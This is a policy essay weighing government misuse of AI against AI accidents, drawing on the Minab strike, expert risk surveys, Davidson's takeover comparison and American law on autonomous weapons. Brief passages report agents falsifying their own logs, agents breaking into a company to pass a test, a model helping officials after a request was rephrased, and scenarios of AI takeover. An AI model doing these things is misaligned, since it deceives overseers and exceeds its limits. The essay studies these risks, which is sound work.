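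EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. They said military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts.

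No published official finding ties civilian deaths in the Iran campaign to an AI system. Bloomberg's sources come closest to making that link, describing a system that passed on an error to people who then decided to attack. The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime and concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. AP's account of the mission's findings, published in The Korea Times as *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

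Some of the reporting suggests that pressure for speed explains part of the failure better than staff deference to the machine does. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about Iranian targets was badly out of date. The warnings came from the Pentagon's own target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The commanders therefore had a computer's warning as well as its recommendation, and they followed the recommendation because it let them move faster. Two of the sources gave the reason as "expediency".

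If the sources are right, the strike is also harder to call a simple accident, because it was closer to recklessness than to negligence. The commanders apparently didn't know this target was a school, but they knew some of their information might be wrong and attacked without checking it.

In March, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. The later reporting shows that "not AI" is too simple, but the point about the search still holds.

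The military's handling of the inquiry fits the argument well. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, says the first checks indicated within a week that the United States was responsible for the strike. By early July the Pentagon still hadn't ordered the usual full review by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators, although commanders still bombing Iran could have learned from it. Leaders may also have feared what the DIA would find. Its assessment of earlier strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump, and Hegseth later fired its director.

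An American official gave CNN a more innocent explanation for the delay, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review and took longer because the failures went back years. But the investigator submitted a first version in April, and the Pentagon still hadn't published any findings by late October. Senators tried to block Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

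The military has made some corrections. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence.

### Whether good organisations can prevent disasters

The argument assumes that a more competent institution would avoid these failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted this. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, he argued that systems with two properties will sometimes fail however good their staff are. One is complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because the system's design makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

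Adding safety devices can make matters worse, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, tight coupling requires strict rules from the centre, and an organisation can't fully have both.

The NotPetya attack is an example of tight coupling. Maersk kept copies of its network directory on about 150 servers that constantly updated each other, and the attack wiped all but one. The company rebuilt its network from the surviving copy, which was on a server in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected.

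A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to do better than Perrow predicted. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres ran dangerous systems for years with few serious accidents. The researchers credited leaders who put safety first, constant training, backups for people and equipment, and a habit of letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. Such organisations also reward people for reporting bad news. In one well-known story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* admitted losing a tool on the flight deck. Officers diverted the aircraft in the air until someone found the tool, and the next day they publicly commended the sailor.

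Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on the organisations that managed American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because few organisations have stronger reasons to be careful. If even they came close to disaster, good intentions and strict discipline were probably not enough to prevent accidents.

Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

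In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It was there partly to watch the radar, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack. If it had hit the radar, it could have caused the false alarm it was meant to prevent. Sagan also found that units often hid or played down their mistakes to avoid blame, and that secrecy kept others from learning about them.

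Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow more strongly. His conclusion seems right about the close calls, but the Berkeley researchers could reasonably count the absence of an accidental nuclear war in their favour. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can treat any accident as confirmation and attribute years without one to luck.

Governments using AI will find it hard to copy the aircraft carriers. Carrier crews practised the same dangerous job for years with equipment they knew well, whereas an agency may get a new model every few months. Expertise also isn't enough to prevent accidents, since leading AI developers had serious ones in 2026 with models they had built themselves. For the most complex and fastest systems, following Perrow's advice to reduce coupling, for instance by slowing decisions down, is probably safer than relying on excellent staff.

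### What slowness protects

Incompetence can also limit the harm a government does. An agency that takes six years to buy a surveillance system can't use it during those years, and one that can't combine its databases will find it harder to track its critics. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that the friction in a large bureaucracy has always limited what leaders can do. Officials have also created delays deliberately, as the officers in Seoul did in 2024.

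In 1972, President Nixon's counsel gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of several hundred of the president's opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe and later gave it to a congressional committee, whose staff found no evidence that the service had acted on it. Examining hundreds of people's finances would have taken many tax inspectors, but an AI system with access to the tax records might do much of it in an afternoon.

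Friction can stop bad orders, but it also delays the repair of harmful systems. The slow replacement of the target database helped cause the Minab strike, and Australia took years to end Robodebt after the first tribunal rulings against it. Friction therefore protects citizens best when an official has to approve something new, and much less once a harmful system is running.

Slow adoption may not last. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that generative AI uses at a group of federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. An agency can now subscribe to a capable model without building anything, so it no longer needs much technical skill to start using AI, though it still needs that skill to notice when the model is wrong.

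Robodebt shows how software can let an institution act on far more cases without making it more competent. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 cases a year and often checked people's earnings with their employers. At its peak, the system sent out about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debt. If 5% of cases were wrong, the old process would have made 1,000 mistakes a year, and a full year at the peak rate would have produced 52,000. Without the checks, the error rate almost certainly rose as well.

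Better AI could reduce the incompetence. An automatic comparison with public maps might have flagged the school in Minab. Forethought also points out that AI systems can be easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search. But METR found that agents have already tried to falsify such records. Government contracts also often forbid an AI company to keep any data, so the company can't look for abuse.

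These tools mainly help an institution that lacks information. The lawyers' advice on Robodebt and the alerts about Iranian targets were already available, and leaders went ahead anyway. Central Command's new AI checks may well find more outdated records, but commanders in a hurry could ignore those warnings too. As long as the Pentagon keeps its findings secret, outsiders will struggle to tell whether commanders are ignoring the warnings.

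## Likelihood, severity and neglect compared

Deliberate misuse of AI by governments has done more harm so far than AI accidents. The internments in Xinjiang alone did more harm than the accidents that AI companies reported in 2026, although how much AI contributed to the internments is uncertain.

Catastrophes that have never happened leave no such record, so researchers mostly ask experts to guess how likely they are.

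### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could change their answers after reading other people's reasons. They estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equally grave harm that is harder to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy.

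On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe, the centralization of power 18%, and AI pursuing its own goals about 17%. The figures fell to 12%, 11% and 9% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

Misuse seems slightly ahead, but the gap is too small to rely on. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from about 15% to 28%. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure comes from a different group of them.

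The categories don't fit the question well either. The category of weapons and cyberattacks includes a lone criminal's malware as well as an army's autonomous weapons. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines power centralization to cover any "entities or groups" with powerful AI, which describes companies at least as well as governments. The experts gave their highest figure, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, which could lead to misuse or an accident.

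The threshold partly explains why all the figures are so high. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did more than $10 billion of damage without AI, so an attack ten times as costly would nearly count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) includes newer forecasts, some from people with such a record, known as superforecasters. In May and June 2026 the institute asked superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%.

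Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, while transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. This ranking slightly favours the view that accidents are likelier than misuse, at least among smaller disasters, although a cyberattack is usually misuse and a military disaster could be either.

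The institute also asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it soon matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Those figures cover misuse and accidents together.

The institute's question about democracy is the one most relevant to governments. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight will become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same. However, a country can become authoritarian without much help from AI, and most authoritarian governments don't cause anything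 close to a global catastrophe.

Officials put misuse first, but they were thinking mainly of other countries. In a survey conducted between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 72% of people who work on American national security ranked "adversarial misuse" among the top three threats to the United States. That wording refers to America's opponents, so the result is little evidence of how respondents saw their own government. They also worried about accidents. The Institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that more than half of the 111 respondents thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was at or above the level they would accept.

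Average estimates of existential risk from AI hide wide disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In an older survey of people working on AI safety and governance, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the median answer was about 10%, but individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

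Experts also use the word "misuse" loosely. In the survey behind Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, nearly 25% of responses mentioned misuse, overuse or something similar, but few explained who would do it or whether they would mean harm.

No good survey seems to have asked how likely government misuse of AI is to cause a catastrophe, compared with AI accidents. So anyone who cites expert opinion for either ranking has to guess how much of the misuse governments would commit.

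### A human dictator or an AI one

The less likely catastrophe could still be the greater threat if it would be much worse. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) compares two extreme cases, one in which a person or small group uses AI to take over the world and one in which an AI takes over for itself.

Davidson begins by comparing the average AI with the average person, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. Developers reward AI for being honest, helpful and kind, and they can watch what it does, and even what it thinks, far more closely than parents can watch a child.

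But an average person doesn't take over the world, and an average AI might not either. The fact that a person or an AI has seized power is evidence about their values, and it can reverse the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that values are scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Of 100 people, 90 score 50 and 10 score 20, for an average of 47. Of 100 possible AI systems, 80 score 90 and 20 score 0, for an average of 72. If only those scoring below 30 would seize power, a human ruler would score 20 and an AI ruler 0. In this example, AI systems have better values than people on average, but an AI ruler has worse values than a human one because AI values vary more.

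Davidson thinks this framing judges AI too harshly. An AI with good goals might still seize power to achieve them, so its decision depends more on whether it accepts human control than on its goals. A takeover would prove that developers had failed to make the AI accept control, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good goals.

The same reasoning makes a human ruler look worse. People vary widely too, and someone willing to seize the world is probably self-obsessed and ruthless. People can also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. An AI would have to be extremely competent to take over, which makes it less likely to make a disastrous mistake, though a human ruler could get the same benefit by following an AI's advice. In the human's favour, a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less to gain from hurting people.

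Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but calls the argument a rough note. One reason for caution is that developers may train future systems mainly by automatically scoring their work. Such systems would learn to finish tasks more than to be kind, and might use the future for things of no value to people. The accidents of 2026 make this worry more serious than when Davidson wrote in January 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a real company to get a pass mark. But they weren't trying to hurt anybody, which fits Davidson's view that cruelty is more of a human problem.

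Some readers of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought its arguments favoured human takeover. One commented on a forum copy that it had left them thinking human takeover would be better on average, though with significant uncertainty. Others said the answer depends on how hard alignment is. They argued that an AI that takes over might have fairly good goals if alignment is easy, but that if it is hard, the AI's goals will probably be terrible and a takeover is also more likely.

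Another reader argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than government misuse of AI to end in extinction. Almost no competent person wants everyone dead, but an AI with unpredictable goals might not care. Extinction is also permanent, while people living under a dictator keep some chance of a better future. A critic replied that Hitler could not replace people with AI, and that a dictator who could might kill nearly all of them. The reader answered that most of what people want, including having everyone cower before them, requires other people.

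The readers seem to be right about extinction, and Davidson about cruelty. An AI indifferent to people has no reason to torture them or to keep them alive. Which takeover is worse therefore depends partly on whether a cruel and permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction.

The comparison also covers only part of government misuse, since most misuse would stop far short of ruling the world. A future world ruler might also start out running a company rather than a government.

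### An example with numbers

Each danger's expected harm is its probability multiplied by its severity. In this example, a severity of 100 means everyone dies. All the numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose there is a 4% chance that a government causes a catastrophe by misusing AI, with a severity of 60 because the most likely result is a lasting dictatorship. Suppose also that a catastrophic accident has a 6% chance and a severity of 80, because an AI might take over without killing everyone. The expected harm is then 2.4 points for misuse and 4.8 for accidents.

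| What changes | Government misuse | Accident | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% × 60 = 2.4 | 6% × 80 = 4.8 | Accident |
| Dictatorship is as bad as extinction | 4% × 100 = 4.0 | 4.8 | Accident |
| Dictatorship is much worse than extinction | 4% × 150 = 6.0 | 4.8 | Misuse |
| An AI ruler keeps some human values | 2.4 | 6% × 50 = 3.0 | Accident |
| AI is easier to control | 2.4 | 1% × 80 = 0.8 | Misuse |
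| Governments are more likely to misuse AI | 10% × 60 = 6.0 | 4.8 | Misuse |
| Companies, not governments, cause half the misuse | 2% × 60 = 1.2 | 4.8 | Accident |

The ranking reverses if the chance of an accident falls below 3% or the chance of misuse rises above 8%. Actual estimates differ by more than enough to reverse it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI will be easy to control, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, while Yampolskiy's figure is about a hundred times as high.

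Severity matters less unless somebody thinks a dictatorship could be worse than extinction. Accidents still rank first if the severity of misuse is raised from 60 to 100, or if the severity of accidents is lowered from 80 to 50. With both changes, misuse ranks first by 4.0 to 3.0. Someone who accepts all of Davidson's argument could therefore put misuse first without changing either probability.

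### How one danger feeds the other

The two dangers aren't independent, although the table presents them that way. If a president stages a coup with an AI army that turns out to be misaligned, the AI could take over without having to defeat an army or steal its weapons.

Suppose that one of the six percentage points for accidents comes from coups in which the AI turns on the ruler, and that the 4% for misuse doesn't include these coups. Preventing government misuse would then reduce expected harm by 3.2 points instead of 2.4, because it would also prevent accidents that account for 1% × 80 = 0.8 points.

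The two dangers can also limit each other. Hadshar points out that people who want power may hesitate to use an AI that could turn on them, and that progress on alignment would remove this worry.

Fear of either catastrophe can do damage before it happens. Fear of accidents can justify merging rival AI projects, despite the power this would give whoever ran the merged project. People who are afraid of a dictator may try to take power first, and a rushed attempt leaves less time to check whether the AI is safe. Hadshar notes that government oversight could also make a coup by a company harder while making one by officials easier.

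Specialists can miss dangers that combine misuse and accident. According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), people who study loss of control worry mostly about a misaligned superintelligence, while people who study the ethics of military AI worry mostly about physical weapons that choose their own targets. Neither concern covers a hacking agent like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE, which an army could release on purpose and then lose control of, long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

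Protecting AI models from theft should reduce both dangers. One of Davidson's readers imagined a large company that refuses to use a model because it seems unsafe, but stores it so badly that somebody steals it. The model would still be unsafe, and the thief would have fewer scruples than the company and the skill to break into it. A foreign intelligence agency could easily fit that description.

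### Where the next dollar would do more good

Roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025. About 600 of them did technical research, much of it on understanding AI systems and keeping them under control. Far fewer people work on how AI could concentrate power. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of a few dozen, at a handful of organisations. She knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered newcomers funding and advice if they applied by February 2026, even if they had no concrete idea yet.

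Government misuse of AI is less neglected than it appears. Courts, legislators, journalists and human rights groups have long tried to restrain governments, and much of that work applies to surveillance or propaganda with AI. The neglected part is the possibility that a ruler could use AI to rule without any human supporters.

Counting safety researchers also understates the attention that accidents get. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may lose customers, so it has a commercial reason to fix the problem. 80,000 Hours doubts that this incentive is enough, because an AI that hides its goals could look like a good product until it is too late. Still, a government planning to misuse AI has no comparable reason to pay for research that would prevent that misuse.

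Extra funding could do more good if spent on the smaller danger, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than those who join later. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that doubling the number of people working on either danger would reduce it by 5%. If 1,000 people work on accidents, adding another 1,000 would remove 5% of 4.8 points, or 0.24. If 50 people work on government misuse, adding another 50 would remove 5% of 2.4 points, or 0.12. Each new person working on misuse would then prevent, on average, ten times as much harm as each new person working on accidents, even though misuse is half as large a danger.

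Government misuse of AI and AI accidents may not be equally easy to reduce. Researchers who study loss of control can run experiments. They can leave fake passwords where a model might try to use them, monitor its written reasoning, or build an off switch that it can't alter. None of these methods is reliable enough on its own, and a more capable model may detect them, but researchers can at least find out when one fails.

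Researchers can also check a model for secret loyalties or train it to refuse illegal orders, which would make a coup harder. But the people who most need to be restrained may have the authority to remove these safeguards. Hadshar says so little work exists that nobody knows how tractable the problem is. Publicity could also backfire by giving plotters ideas or starting a scramble for power. Hadshar therefore advises most people to keep the danger in mind for now and leave direct work to those well placed to do it.

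In the example, the advantage of working on misuse disappears if doubling the effort reduces the danger by 0.5% instead of 5%. The lower figure is plausible if leaders can simply switch the safeguards off. But finding out which figure is closer would be cheap while the field is so small, so even someone who thinks accidents are the greater danger has a good reason to fund some of the work on misuse.

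## Restraints inside a country: law, oversight and suppliers' limits

A leader can remove some safeguards with a signature, but removing others would take a vote in the legislature or a court fight. A signature is enough to remove many of the rules on military and intelligence AI, because the best-known AI laws don't cover those uses.

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets conditions for many others. But Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on what the system is used for rather than who runs it, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency but not police using the same software to look for burglars.

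The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so each would have to fill the gap left by the AI Act's exclusion with its own law. The exclusion also gives governments a reason to describe police work as national security. In 2020, in a case about phone data that companies had to give to British intelligence agencies, the EU's highest court ruled that merely invoking national security doesn't put a measure outside EU law. It is unclear how far that ruling would limit the exclusion.

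The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence. It also lets states exempt work that protects their "national security interests" from the convention's rules, including those on oversight, though they are still supposed to respect human rights law and democratic institutions.

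### A rule the Pentagon can rewrite

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which the deputy defence secretary approved. Its latest known version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The legal website Lawfare explains that the directive only determines which weapons need an extra review, although many people think it bans some weapons. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone uses it. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and the directive's vague terms.

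The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is its vaguest term and may be its most important. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. That overstates the rule, because Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that a person can assess the situation and release a weapon that then operates by itself.

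In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance. Biden's guidance, which lasted less than two years, had forbidden agencies to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

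The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and no new version seems to have become public since the deadline passed in early September. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His argument is reassuring about accidents but not misuse, since a president planning a coup would also want reliable weapons.

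### What Congress has put into law

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. The following year's act added annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The latest act to become law, for fiscal 2026, requires written notice of every waiver under the directive within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration.

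None of this lets Congress block a weapon. The Pentagon could also send fewer notices by rewriting the directive to require fewer waivers, although it would then have to explain the change.

The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Only systems with at least 500 users a year count as major, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful might have far fewer. A hacking agent that 20 people operate could fall outside the requirement. According to Lawfare, a separate section requires each intelligence agency to track the safety and fairness of its AI, among other things.

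The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much firmer rules for fiscal 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would:

- require a way for people to supervise a system, intervene and stop it
- preserve the data and logic behind each choice of target
- create a register of failures and near misses
- forbid AI to make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

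It would also rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose staff Hegseth roughly halved in 2025 and whose funds the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version left much more to the Pentagon. Which of these rules become law depends on the compromise text that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December.

Horowitz thinks Congress could make a real difference by passing a law that requires human decisions about the use of force. A statute is harder to undo than a directive, but a government can still dispute its definitions. The directive covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets without further human intervention, while one Senate bill would cover weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" them. The "or" might extend the bill to some systems that choose targets but leave the firing to people.

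That difference matters because people approved the strike on the school in Minab, so a law that applied only to weapons firing on their own would not have covered it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

### Laws against spying at home

In NSPM-11, Trump forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The privacy group EPIC calls such promises lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge of National Security?* (2026) objects more specifically that presidents, Congress and the courts have disagreed for decades about which surveillance is lawful. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

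Lawful surveillance can still be alarming. American agencies can buy location records from data brokers in cases where they would need a warrant to demand them from a phone company. That mattered less when an analyst had to read the records. AI could combine them with social media posts and produce a file on everyone who attended a protest. Forethought wants Congress to close the data-broker loophole. The Senate draft would bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, but Liang describes it as less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic bills.

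In the past, such laws seem to have restrained governments without stopping them. After a Senate inquiry exposed widespread spying on Americans, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, which required a secret court's approval for many wiretaps. From 2001 President George W. Bush let the NSA bypass that court. The New York Times revealed the programme in 2005 after a leak, and in 2008 Congress legalised much of what the agency had been doing. The law had made the programme risky enough that the government hid it, but critics could accuse the government of breaking the law only after the leak.

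### Logs that legislators can read

Forethought's proposals would make leaks less necessary. Agencies would have to log how they use AI and treat the logs as federal records, which officials can't legally destroy at will. Software would send suspicious entries to a court or a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would get more capacity to examine secret systems.

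Officials could evade this oversight by running a model off the official network, classifying the logs so highly that hardly any legislator could see them, or destroying the logs. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of its interrogations of terrorism suspects, and prosecutors never charged anyone. Yet the Senate Intelligence Committee later reconstructed much of the programme from more than six million pages of CIA documents. Thorough records are hard to erase completely, though the committee didn't publish its summary until 2014, years after the programme had ended.

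AI could shorten that delay by searching millions of logs in hours. The software would have to be independent of the agency, and the logs would also need protection from the AI agents themselves, since METR found that agents had tried to falsify their own records. Logs are also useful only if someone can obtain them, and the Pentagon's handling of the Minab inquiry shows how long an administration can keep legislators waiting.

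### Whistleblowers

An insider can tell legislators which logs to ask for. Forethought wants national security staff to be freer to take complaints to Congress. Currently, American intelligence employees who want legal protection generally have to go through official channels first, and those channels can be blocked.

In August 2019 an intelligence official complained that President Trump was pressing Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence agencies' inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, which should have sent it to Congress within days, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back for weeks. It reached Congress after the dispute became public and led to Trump's first impeachment. The complaint channel eventually worked, but Trump fired the inspector general the following April, which was a clear warning to the next one.

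Automation also leaves fewer people to blow the whistle. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal operation has a 1% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. If 2,000 people know, somebody will almost certainly report it. If 20 know, the chance is about 18%. Better legal protection might raise each person's chance to 5%, which would raise the chance that at least one of the 20 reports it to about 64%. Protection therefore becomes more valuable as the staff shrinks, but it has no effect once the operation needs no staff.

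### Requiring more than one person

A government could also require several people to approve a dangerous action. Forethought suggests this for autonomous weapons. It also suggests limiting how much force one person can command and using software to stop a weapon from working outside a set area. These measures would make it harder to use an army's robots against the capital.

In the best-known example, two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile from its silo, so neither can start a war alone. But the president can order the launch without anyone else's consent. The rule was designed to control subordinates, and a rule meant to prevent coups would have to bind the leader.

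Since 2018, a British minister who approves an intelligence agency's request to intercept someone's communications has also needed the approval of a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. Commissioners rarely refuse. That could mean that agencies now prepare their requests carefully or that the judges are too trusting, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of refusals alone.

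A ruler could get round any such rule by appointing loyal people to every post that has a vote. This is harder if different institutions fill those posts, for example when one approval comes from a court and another from the legislature.

Most of the decisions that matter for a coup, such as moving autonomous weapons into a capital or changing whose orders they obey, could wait an hour for a second signature. Commanders reasonably object that getting three signatures before shooting down a missile could take too long to protect a city, so defensive weapons could keep firing under rules that several people had approved beforehand.

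### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could also train AI to refuse some instructions. Forethought supports "law-following AI", which would put the law ahead of its instructions. A narrower version would refuse only to help overthrow the constitutional order. Coups used to need the consent of soldiers and officials, and either kind of AI could partly replace that check.

It is hard to decide which laws an AI system should follow and how sure it must be before refusing an order. Lawyers argue for years about whether a military strike was proportionate, but an order to arrest the legislature is much easier to recognise as illegal. A rule against helping with coups is therefore more practical than a rule against all illegal orders, though a clever plotter would split the coup into tasks that each looked ordinary, as the hackers in the GTG-1002 case did with their cyberattack.

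Mistaken refusals are also a serious problem. Suppose commanders give 100,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and the AI refuses 99% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would stop nearly all ten unlawful orders, but also about 1,000 lawful ones. A commander who had lost soldiers to a mistaken refusal would want a way to override refusals, and a president planning a coup could use the same override. An enemy might also learn to trigger refusals, for instance by painting hospital markings on an arms depot.

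Sending doubtful orders to a military lawyer outside the commander's control would reduce the harm from mistakes. The 1,000 lawful orders would be delayed, and the ten unlawful ones would reach someone who could report them.

No public evidence shows how well this would work in an army. Results from existing models are discouraging. Claude helped Chinese officials after they rephrased a request, and Mythos 5 attacked targets that, when asked, it identified as real. A government with its own copy of a model could also retrain it to obey. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many such safeguards, but argues that some would be hard for the leader to remove alone and that others might prevent an opportunity for a coup.

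### The cost of going slower

In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the military must accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" because moving too slowly is riskier. Trump blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that kept the best tools from soldiers. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI could be out of date within six months.

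Forethought takes the worry seriously, since protecting a democracy is no use if a foreign rival defeats it, and prefers safeguards that cause little delay. Logging probably qualifies, because a commander can act without waiting for an auditor, and so does protecting whistleblowers. Refusals and extra approvals cause more delay, so the case for them is strongest where a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

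Rounds's point is a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against broad ones. A requirement that a person decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon won't become obsolete when a better model comes out.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If the law leaves a gap, a supplier can try to fill it by contract. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

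In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum, which *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) connects to a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label typically reserved for companies from countries the United States considers adversaries (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

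The court rulings seem to contradict each other because the Pentagon used two laws, and each led to a separate case. Anthropic (2026) explains the difference between the laws in its appeal brief.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts it can affect | Defence Department | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Court | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
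| First ruling | 26 March: label blocked | 8 April: label stays during the case |
| Later ruling | August: unconstitutional retaliation | 25 September: label upheld, 2–1 |

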